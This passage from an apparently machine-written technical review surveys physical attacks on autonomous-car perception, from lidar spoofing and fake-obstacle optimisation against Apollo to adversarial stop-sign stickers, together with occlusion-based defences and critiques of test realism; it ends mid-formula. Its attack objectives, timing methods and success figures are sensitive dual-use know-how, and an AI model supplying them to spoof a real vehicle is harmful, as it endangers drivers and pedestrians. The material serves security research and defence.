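# Sensor Spoofing and Altered Road Signs in Autonomous Driving: Attacks on Camera, Lidar, Map and Language Inputs, and the Evidence on Self-Supervised Defences

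## How an automated car perceives the road and what an attacker can change

In an automated car, software does some or all of the driving. Engineers grade the automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive under all road conditions without help. Driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a person's supervision are level 2, and robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are level 4. Both depend on perception, the stage at which software uses sensor signals to estimate what is on the road and where.

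An attacker can interfere with a car's perception without breaking into its computers, by changing what reaches its sensors. Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor false physical signals, such as laser pulses, so that it detects something that is not there or misses something that is. An attacker can also alter an object in front of the sensor, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor does in the company's robotaxis. Lidar, a laser rangefinder, supplies three-dimensional geometry. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

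### From a laser echo to the brakes

Suppose such a car approaches a junction at 30 miles per hour. A stop sign stands at the kerb, and a parked car blocks part of the lane.

The lidar fires short pulses of infrared light and times the echoes. Most commercial units, according to *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), work at a wavelength of 905 nanometres and steer the beam with moving parts or mirrors. The unit registers when and in which direction each pulse leaves, and then when the echo arrives. Since the light covers the distance twice, the range is

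d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between firing and echo. (*3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) also divides by the refractive index of the medium, which is 1 for air.) Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. An echo after 66.7 nanoseconds therefore means a round trip of 20 metres and an object 10 metres away, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the car's own echo from somebody else's pulse. If a stranger's laser reaches the receiver 10 nanoseconds ahead of the true echo and the unit accepts it, the parked car's bumper moves 1.5 metres closer. Other lidar designs, which *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) sets beside this one, use a continuous laser and infer the travel time from a shift in phase or frequency.

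One full scan produces a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space. The parked car appears in it as a dense cluster, and the stop sign as a small flat patch with no readable text.

The camera supplies the text on signs. A trained neural network, the detector, processes each image and returns a list of objects. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) represent this list as a set of triples in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" that covers 48 studies of perception attacks. Each triple contains a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. For the stop sign, these might be a rectangle in the upper right of the image, the label "stop sign" and a score of 0.94. The software typically discards objects whose score falls below a threshold, so an attacker can succeed by lowering the score as well as by changing the label or shifting the box. A lidar detector does the same with the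 point cloud, but its boxes are three-dimensional.

Sensor fusion can combine these streams at several stages. *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed sensor data; middle fusion, which merges features computed inside a network; and late fusion, which merges the finished decisions of separate detectors. Many current bird's-eye-view models fuse at the feature level, converting each sensor's data into a common top-down grid and detecting objects there. Early fusion works less well when the sensors drift out of alignment in space or time. A late-fusion system might project the lidar's box for the parked car onto the camera image and accept a match if the overlap with the camera's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a set value.

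How many sensors an attacker must deceive then depends on how the software handles disagreements between them. If it accepts any object that either sensor reports, an attacker must deceive both to hide the parked car, but one false lidar object is enough to cause braking. If it accepts only objects that both sensors report, the attacker must deceive both to add a false object but only one to hide a real one.

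A tracker then links detections across frames. It commonly uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will appear and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Trackers usually open a track only after several detections and close it only after several misses, so a single bad frame has little effect. A prediction module extrapolates the motion of other road users, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance at 30 miles per hour at around 15 metres, so the planner must decide to stop for the stop sign before the car gets closer than that.

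### Maps, language models and other designs

Some cars also carry a high-definition map, a detailed stored record of lanes, signs and signals. Waymo treats the map as another input and calls it a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors add anything. If the map lists the stop sign, the car can plan to stop even when the camera misses the sign. The map does not help with the parked car or with a stop sign that a road crew put up this morning. The car must also know its own position accurately to use the map.

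A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which such a model works beside an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the language model can contribute a signal to turn around or take another route even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone.

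The 2025 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* describes the same pairing of a slow language model with a fast driving module in several research systems. *VLM-CASE* (2026) also lists models such as EMMA, which map camera input directly to a planned trajectory. In these models, a misread sign can alter the path without a separate planner in between.

Not all companies keep separate modules. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which process raw sensor data and output steering commands. Waymo retains explicit objects and road elements inside its model, and an independent layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. How well that layer protects against an attack that hides a car depends on whether it uses sensor data or the same list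 of objects, and Waymo does not specify which in either of its accounts.

### What counts as an attack

Let f be a perception model, x an input and y the correct output. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in Δ

where Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker. In purely digital work Δ often contains every change too small for a person to notice, which researchers write as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A sticker is a different case: the change may be large and visible but must stay within a small area. For a lidar, Δ holds the points that a spoofing device can add, move or suppress. To find a good δ, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the model's loss, the number that training had driven down. Designers of physical patches average this loss over many angles, distances and lighting conditions, because a pattern that works from only one spot is useless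 against a moving car.

Attacks fall broadly into two kinds, depending on the attacker's goal. An injection attack makes the car detect an object that isn't there, and a removal attack makes it miss a real one. Mislabelling, such as when the model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, fits neither kind.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate exactly how each pixel or point affects the loss. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and either studies the model's outputs or builds the attack on a substitute model, hoping it also works on the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, while most attacks on lidar and radar were white-box.

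An attacker may also know how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it. The paper also recommends running many attacks and scoring the defence against the most damaging one for each image. Even researchers who try to follow such advice often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the inventors had attempted adaptive tests. Withstanding only attacks that predate a defence is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

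Corruption is accidental damage to the sensor data, such as the effects of fog, snow, blur or sensor noise. A corruption test measures a model's average error under such conditions, while an attack test measures the worst error that an opponent can find within Δ. A model may cope with nearly all fog and still fail on one carefully chosen pattern, so good results in bad weather do not establish resistance to attack. Fog and heavy rain can also hinder an attacker, because they weaken a spoofing laser as well as the lidar's own pulses.

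### Self-supervised learning and its three uses

Most detectors learn to reproduce boxes that people have drawn around cars and signs. Self-supervised learning instead computes its training target from the data. In the contrastive version, a network converts each input into a vector, and training moves the vectors of two views of the same scene closer together and those of different scenes further apart. The two views might be differently cropped copies of a photograph, or a camera image and a lidar scan from the same instant.

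Write s⁺ for the similarity of the matching pair, s₁ to s_K for the similarities to K other scenes, and τ for a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss for one scene is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ) ) ]

Calculating the loss requires no human labels. With τ = 0.5, a matching similarity of 0.9 and similarities of 0.1 for two other scenes, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction drops to one third and the loss rises to 1.10.

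Engineers can put such a loss to three quite different uses:

- **Pre-training.** The network learns from large amounts of unlabelled driving data, and a shorter round of training with labels then turns it into a detector. Nothing in this procedure involves an attacker, so any resistance to attack is a by-product that somebody has to measure.
- **Adversarial training.** An inner step searches for the δ that makes the self-supervised loss as large as possible, and an outer step adjusts the model to make that worst loss small. The model practises against attacks, but only against those in the chosen Δ.
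- **Detection of inconsistent data.** The perception model stays as it is, and a second component raises an alarm when, say, the camera image and the lidar scan no longer match. The figures to look for are the share of attacks that trigger the alarm and the rate of false alarms on ordinary drives.

Each use of a method needs its own evidence. High accuracy in a pre-trained detector does not show that it can spot spoofed data, and reliably raising an alarm about spoofing does not recover a car that the attack has hidden.

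### Success rates and kinds of test

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a trial, which could be a single frame, the car's whole approach to an object, or a complete drive.

Wang and colleagues measured how much an attack's success against a sign detector can differ from its effect on the car's driving. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them along a road from 45 metres away down to 4, and ran the detectors on the video. The most effective pattern had a component-level success rate of 71.2%. The team then fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller, and made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The simulated car never crossed the stop line with any of the patterns.

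Braking distance explains most of the gap. With one pattern, the detector still had a 90.4% detection rate between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake. The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It equals the plain average of the miss rates over nine distance bands, and the same average for an unaltered sign is about 66%, because that detector found no unaltered signs beyond 20 metres. The zero violation rate applies only to those patterns. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle's braking and the sign's apparent size at each distance, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

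Their study combined physical signs with simulated driving. Tests in general fall into a rough order of realism:

| Kind of test | What is real | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital data | Recorded images or scans, which researchers alter on a computer | Whether anyone could produce the change physically |
| Simulation | Driving software that reacts to its own earlier decisions | Sensor physics and natural light |
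| Bench | A physical sensor or onboard computer in a laboratory | Motion, long range and weather |
| Test track | A moving vehicle and a physical attack | Ordinary traffic, and often the commercial software |
| Production car | The sensors and software that customers use | The internal cause of the car's reaction |

Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed use only digital data or simulation. The reviewers attribute this to cost, safety rules and access to equipment, and call for more work on test tracks and with real hardware connected to simulated roads.

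### Why a perception error need not become a crash

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) systematise 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They draw each attack as a graph that runs from the physical interference, through errors in successive modules, to a physical consequence, and they attach a condition to every link. In most cases, the outcome depends on three properties of an error: how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts, and how close to the car it appears.

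Their worked example is a ghost vehicle that an attacker adds to the lidar data with a laser. To cause hard braking directly, the ghost must appear very near the car, but spoofing objects closer than 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. It looks more practical to place the ghost at medium range and move it over several frames. The tracker then accepts it, the prediction module extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict.

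At the junction, hiding the parked car takes a sustained attack because trackers tolerate occasional missed detections, and the camera may still detect the car when the lidar does not. A hidden stop sign causes a violation only if no map supplies the sign, and a collision only if other traffic is crossing. Software design also affects whether an attack works. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths trajectories before it predicts motion and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. An attack that tries to make a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore fail there, even though it works on the prediction network in isolation.

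Published attacks have seldom been tested against these obstacles. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, Zhang and colleagues found only 4 that their inventors had evaluated under sensor fusion. This does not show how many of the other 55 would fail. The graphs rest on expert judgement, as two specialists drew each one separately and then reconciled the differences. In a pilot study with 15 researchers in the field, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every point of accuracy, but only 53% approved of the way they handle uncertainty. The survey also covers only the modular chain, so its reassuring findings may not apply to end-to-end networks or systems built on foundation models.

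Later modules can also make an earlier error worse. Zhang and colleagues took recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset and switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, but this was too short for the prediction module to use, so the car's forecast disappeared. In another trial, they shifted the automated car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

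## False objects in lidar data, 2015 to 2021

The first lidars that researchers attacked could not distinguish another device's pulses from their own echoes. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues exploited this on an ibeo LUX 3, an automotive lidar with four scanning layers and a range of 200 metres. A light detector picked up the lidar's pulses, and a laser sent matching pulses back from another position. The only real object was a wall one metre from the sensor, but the lidar also reported echoes at 20 and 50 metres.

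The team then delayed its pulses by a chosen amount. Light takes 1.33 microseconds to travel 200 metres and back, so the lidar must accept returning light for at least that long after each pulse. A false pulse that arrives in this window registers as a point, and the delay sets the point's distance. Several pulses in sequence produced copies of the wall at 40, 50 and 70 metres. The lidar's built-in tracker classified the copies as "unknown big" and sometimes as a car, but could not track them steadily. One copy received three new object numbers in less than half a second.

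Petit and colleagues could not place a false object nearer than 20 metres. They attributed this to a delay of 64 nanoseconds in their cables and circuits, although by d = ct/2 this accounts for only about 10 metres. A more basic obstacle is that a device that waits for a lidar pulse before sending its own always sends it late, so the false object appears behind the device and a car would reach the attacker first.

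In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) made false points appear between a lidar and a spoofing device 12 metres away. Their target, the Velodyne VLP-16, is a rotating lidar with 16 layers and a range of 100 metres. It fires at constant intervals, so an attacker who picks up one pulse can predict the following ones and time a false echo to arrive very soon after one of them leaves, making the false point appear nearer than the device.

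The VLP-16 never showed more than ten false points, all within a two-degree span of its horizontal view, because a rotating lidar registers outside light only while its receiver faces the source. Shin and colleagues calculated that an opening of less than 0.005 degrees would be enough for the receiver to catch the lidar's own echoes. Narrowing the opening would hinder an attacker but also make the lidar less sensitive. The braking distance from 60 miles per hour is 55 metres, and at that distance two degrees span 1.9 metres, about the width of a car, so ten false points may still matter on a fast road. The team did not test whether any detection software would mistake the points for a car.

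The same study introduced a cruder removal attack, saturation, which floods the receiver with so much light that it cannot register changes. A weak light source produced scattered false points, while a strong one blinded the lidar completely in one sector. When strong light struck the curved cover glass at an angle, false points also appeared in directions away from the source, probably because of refraction or reflection. A car could easily detect the overload and pull over, but it would have lost its view in that direction, and Shin and colleagues found no function in the lidar that reported the overload.

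### Making the detector report a vehicle

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, extended the attack to driving software. With better equipment, they could place around 100 points in a VLP-16's data, spread over all 16 layers and 8 degrees of horizontal view. About 60 of these points were reliable. They recorded the points indoors and digitally added them to lidar data that Baidu's Apollo team had collected on roads in Sunnyvale, California. They then ran Apollo's perception software on the combined point clouds.

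The researchers first tried attacks that did not use knowledge of how the detector worked. They replayed points from the 2017 study and from their own, placed the points at 100 angles around the car, and generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each. Apollo reported no false obstacles. A real car a few metres ahead covers a much wider angle and produces many more points than these attacks did.

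Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, seen from above, and computes eight features for each cell, such as the number of points and their mean height. A neural network takes these features, rather than the raw points, and outputs several values per cell. One is "objectness", the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and another is "positiveness", the confidence in the detection. Apollo groups cells with an objectness above 0.5 into clusters, and keeps a cluster as an obstacle if its average positiveness exceeds 0.1.

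The attacker therefore needs both values to be high in the cells just ahead of the car. Cao and colleagues expressed this as a loss to minimise:

L = Σ (1 − P·O)·M

The sum runs over all cells, P and O are a cell's positiveness and objectness, and M is a weight that peaks at the target position and fades around it. The optimiser may change only three numbers: the angle that rotates the recorded points, the distance that shifts them, and the factor that stretches their height. These limits keep the result close to what the laser can physically produce. The team also rewrote Apollo's feature calculation as a smooth function so that they could compute how a small change in each number affects the loss. This method requires white-box access to the model and the code around it.

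Plain optimisation often failed because the loss surface was bumpy at a small scale and almost flat at a large one. Small steps got stuck in a nearby dip, and large steps went in unhelpful directions. Cao and colleagues laid a grid of starting positions over the target area and optimised from each. On 300 frames from a 30-second drive, this raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%, where success meant creating a fake obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. With 60 spoofed points, the rate was about 75%. Apollo labelled every successful fake as a vehicle, although the loss did not include a term for that label.

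Some of the points in the false vehicle came from Apollo's own processing, which flattens the point cloud into a grid. This loses height information and can merge reflections from the road surface into an obstacle. One fake that began with 20 injected points ended up with 283. The patterns also remained effective despite some change in the scene. When the team applied a successful 60-point pattern to the next 15 frames, about 1.5 seconds of driving, it still worked in more than 75% of cases on average.

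Cao and colleagues then fed sequences of successful frames into Apollo's simulator. In one scenario, a false obstacle appeared in front of a moving car, and the car slowed from 43 kilometres per hour to zero within a second. In another, a false obstacle kept the car stopped at a traffic light after it turned green. Apollo drives around a stationary obstacle only if it has at least 15 metres of space, so it stopped for these nearer ones. The simulator has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as Apollo plans. The emergency stop would require a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary cars can achieve. The result is good evidence that Apollo would decide to stop, but it does not show how a real car would move.

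### Why so few points are enough

In KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives, a car directly ahead has around 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees, so it was unclear why 60 points across 8 degrees could pass for one. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) looked for situations in which a real car returns few points. They found two: another vehicle hides most of the car, or the car is far away.

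They tested both ideas by moving real points. From 100 KITTI scans they took the points of a partly hidden car and placed them 5 to 8 metres in front of the automated car, with nothing in between. They repeated this with 100 cars from more than 30 metres away. Three detectors of different design still found a car every time. In 99.5% of cases, their confidence scores changed by less than 10% for the partly hidden cars and by less than 7.5% for the distant ones.

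These detections contradict the way a lidar works. A solid car six metres ahead on an open road stops nearly every beam that hits it, so it cannot appear as a few dozen scattered points with the road visible behind them. Sun and colleagues traced the error to two otherwise useful properties of detectors. First, detectors must recognise a partly hidden car from its visible part. Their networks respond mainly to patterns within a small area, so they may never learn to require the vehicle hiding the rest of the car, which stands some distance away. Second, detectors are designed to recognise a car wherever it is.

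An attacker can use this flaw without knowing anything about the detector. Sun and colleagues collected 100 point patterns from partly hidden cars in KITTI and generated another 100 by simulating lidar beams on a partly covered three-dimensional car model. Their improved equipment could reliably place up to 200 points within 10 degrees, and they set this as the attacker's limit. They added the patterns to around 15,000 KITTI scans. The success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors once a pattern had more than 60 points, and levelled off at around 85% above 80 points. One pattern of 38 points worked against all three.

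Most of these patterns existed only on a computer. The team also produced two of them with a real laser, one with 140 points and one with 47, recorded what the lidar registered, and inserted the recordings into the KITTI scans:

| Detector | How it represents the point cloud | Success rate of the two laser recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.0 | A grid seen from above, with fixed features | 87.7% |
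| PointPillars | Vertical columns, with learned features | 98.1% |
| PointRCNN | Individual points | 74.9% |

The optimised attack of 2019 did not transfer to other models in this way. Sun and colleagues used it to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none worked on PointPillars or PointRCNN. The newer attack needs no access to the model, so others could reuse it as a test, and it was later used to test a self-supervised detector.

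As PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training, the attack succeeded more often. Sun and colleagues also tried a simple form of adversarial training, in which they added two false cars to every training scan and trained the detectors to ignore them. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but detection of the hardest real cars, which are often partly hidden, worsened by more than 10%. The detectors seem to have learned to reject more cars with few lidar points in general, without learning when such a car is physically possible.

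### Two defences based on occlusion

Sun and colleagues' first defence, CARLO, leaves the detector unchanged and checks each box it reports. A beam that returns from a certain point must have travelled through empty air to get there. CARLO divides the box into small cells and computes

f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

The value of f is low for a real car, which blocks the view of its own interior, and high for a false car, because most beams pass straight through it. On the training data the values for real and false cars did not overlap, but calculating f took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, which is too long for a car in traffic.

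A faster check counts points. Seen from the sensor, each box covers a cone of beams, and CARLO computes

g = points behind the box / all points in the cone

Suppose the cone contains 500 points. If a real car fills it, perhaps 20 beams pass through the windows and g is 0.04. If the box instead contains 60 false points and the other 440 beams reach the road and buildings behind it, g is 0.88. Reflections from the ground make this measure less accurate, so CARLO uses it only for clear cases and uses the first check for the rest. The two checks together take about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

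CARLO reduced the mean attack success rate from around 80% to 5.5%, and kept it below 9.5% even when the attacker used the full 200 points. It detected about 95% of the false cars. Of the objects it rejected, at most 0.5% were real, and all of these were at least 40 metres away. Accuracy on ordinary scans rose slightly because CARLO also rejected some of the detectors' mistakes, such as a flower bed that one had classified as a vehicle.

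The second defence, sequential view fusion, builds the missing information into the model. When the software projects the point cloud onto the sensor's view, a hidden car and the vehicle that hides it appear side by side, and the gaps in a false car become visible. Earlier detectors had combined this front view with a top-down or three-dimensional one. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them and found them as easy to fool as plain PointPillars, because the top-down or three-dimensional view dominated the result.

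They therefore made the front view a separate first step. One network uses it to assign every point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, and an ordinary three-dimensional detector then processes the point cloud with these probabilities attached. The attack's mean success rate fell to 2.3%, and it stayed below 4.5% at the full budget. The defence requires retraining and slightly reduces accuracy. Average precision, KITTI's standard detection score, dropped on moderately difficult cars from 76.9 to 74.1 for PointPillars and from 78.6 to 76.6 for PointRCNN.

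Both defences also withstood adaptive attacks, but the attacks were weak. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to shrink the box that the detector draws around the false points, so that it contained less free space. Against sequential view fusion, the attacker tried to raise the first network's vehicle probability, which stayed below 0.2, compared with an average of 0.73 for real vehicles. In both cases the optimiser could only rotate and shift the points as a block, which hardly changes the size of the box or the gaps between points. Sun and colleagues did not test an attack that arranges each point separately. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may break the defences, and that if an attacker could place around 1,500 points, the model would arguably have no way to tell a false car from a real one.

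### What the experiments took for granted

All four studies relied on lidars with predictable timing. Petit and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both suggested irregular firing as a countermeasure, because an attacker who cannot predict the next pulse cannot place a point in front of the spoofing device. The two later teams still used the VLP-16 and assumed predictable timing. That assumption no longer holds for newer sensors with randomised firing.

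The targets also stood still. Petit and colleagues worked indoors at short range. They calculated that at 100 metres, neighbouring pulses from their lidar would be almost 1.5 metres apart, while the opening of their light detector measured five millimetres, so a single detector would probably miss the pulses needed for synchronisation. Shin and colleagues reported that their spoofing worked in sunlight. They proposed following the target at the same speed or waiting for it at the roadside, but tried neither. Cao and colleagues called aiming at a moving car a main open problem, and Sun and colleagues left road tests to future work.

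These studies added false points to lidar scans from earlier drives. The points came from a laboratory or a computer, within limits that the teams had measured on a bench, so no lidar recorded a road scene and an attacker's laser at the same time. This is a reasonable way to study a detector, but it gives weaker evidence about whether an attacker could add the points to a passing car's lidar data. The flaw that Sun and colleagues found is in the models and does not depend on which laser the attacker uses. The success rates are mostly for single scans, before any tracking, and apply to detectors that use lidar alone.

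## Altered road signs and markings, from 2017

An altered road sign stays in place and every passing camera records it, so the attacker, unlike a lidar spoofer, does not have to time anything or aim at a moving car. But the camera's distance and angle change as the car moves, and the light varies, so a pattern that misleads a network in one photograph may have no effect in the next.

Much of the difficulty in designing a pattern that makes a classifier misread a sign comes from distance. A distant sign covers only a few of the camera's pixels, so fine detail blurs into an average colour. The classifiers in the best-known early study also shrank every sign to 32 by 32 pixels. On a stop sign 76 centimetres high, each pixel then covers about 2.4 centimetres, and details much smaller than that disappear. An oblique view squeezes the pattern, sun and shade shift its colours, and a printer cannot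 reproduce every colour that a computer calculates. To work under these conditions, a pattern needs fairly large areas of printable colour, and its designer has to optimise it for many views at once.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these requirements into a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, which they published in final form in 2018. It searches for the change δ that minimises

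λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but cannot change the background. The first term keeps the masked change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours outside the printer's range. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, so the product is zero for a printable colour.

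The last term makes the pattern robust. J measures how far the classifier's output f is from y*, the label the attacker wants, and E averages this distance over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are digital variations in cropping and brightness. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects.

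They shaped some of the masks like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. To find good positions, they first applied the method to the whole sign, favouring changes to few pixels. The changes clustered where the classifier was most vulnerable, so they placed the masks there.

The team trained two classifiers, one on 17 kinds of US sign (91% test accuracy) and one on German signs with US stop signs added (95.7%). In the standing test, a camera photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the driving test, a phone on a car filmed the approach from about 76 metres at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier processed every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier returned the chosen speed limit, 45 for the first classifier and 80 for the second, and had correctly classified an unaltered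 sign under the same conditions.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Standing test | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that imitate graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | No test |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Each of the 15 positions accounts for almost seven percentage points of the success rate. The graffiti stickers failed at five positions, four of them at the shortest distance. Some successes were narrow. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a confidence of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop".

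In all these tests, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before the classifier processed it. A car has to find the sign first, and this difference became the main point of dispute.

### The objection from distance and detection

In July 2017, the month the first version of the RP2 study appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered signs might pose little danger to a moving car. An approaching car photographs the sign from many distances and angles. If a pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, the detector misses the sign in a few frames and recognises it in the others, so a majority vote over recent frames gives the right answer. The attacks also seemed to weaken with distance, so the vote would begin with many correct frames taken while the car was still far away.

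To test this, they took 100 photographs of stop signs, altered them with three standard attacks on the detector YOLO, and printed the signs on A4 paper. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by one of the attacks. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. The detector rarely mislabelled an altered sign. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

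One pattern, which the researchers had designed against a separate sign classifier, had more effect at a longer distance, probably because it was coarser. It lowered the detector's recognition rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and loses effect at others.

The printed tests support this only weakly. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack could not reduce detection much further. The three attacks also optimise a pattern for a single digital image, without accounting for other distances. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of the optimisation in their attack on YOLO went towards irrelevant outputs, and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

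Eykholt and colleagues' signs seemed to be such patterns. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from the RP2 study, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier. The RP2 tests cropped each sign closely and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so they may have varied these less than they seemed to. A detector rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern appears at a different position within the box each time. Each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the RP2 classifiers received, so an attacker may have to alter more pixels. A detector can also use the sign's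 surroundings, which cropping removes.

They also found the reported robustness hard to explain. If one pattern works across a range of distances and angles, the network's errors must be consistent across all those views, and it was unclear why training would produce such errors. Close cropping seemed a simpler explanation.

The criticism of the cropping was justified, because a classifier that needs signs cropped by hand is no use in a car. But the experiment used patterns that Eykholt and colleagues had designed for other networks, so their failure against YOLO does not show that a pattern designed for YOLO would fail. Lu and colleagues explicitly did not claim that detectors are immune.

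Eykholt and colleagues later repeated their test with random crops that still contained most of the sign. Their two classifiers returned the attacker's chosen speed limit in 70% and 60% of cases, and a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100%. Imprecise cropping alone therefore does not defeat the stickers. New experiments were needed to test whether a pattern could also stop a detector from finding the sign.

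### Hiding a sign, changing its label and creating a false one

Hiding a stop sign could lead a car to drive through a junction without stopping, and a false stop sign could make it brake for no reason.

Lu's own group soon hid a printed stop sign from the Faster R-CNN detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) took frames from 12 videos of stop signs and searched for one pattern that lowered the detector's highest stop-sign score, averaged over all frames. Three such patterns worked reliably when the researchers inserted them into videos digitally. When printed and placed on a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, much more extreme pattern hid the sign, although poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

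Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to a newer version of YOLO. This detector divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. The adapted attack minimises the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes, because the detector misses the sign only when every box falls below the detection threshold. The first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the team placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and the smoother patterns worked from further away.

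In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tried to change the label that the Faster R-CNN detector gives a stop sign. The detector first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one, so their method lowers the average loss over all the regions. It recolours the red part of the sign and leaves the white lettering unchanged. In a car park, the team placed each of three altered signs beside an ordinary one and drove towards them from about 60 metres. The detector recognised the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised the sign with the "person" pattern as a stop sign in one frame out of 405, and never recognised the other two altered signs as stop signs, in videos of 445 and 367 frames.

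Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, both hid signs and created false ones. For hiding, they minimised

αC + βp + c/D

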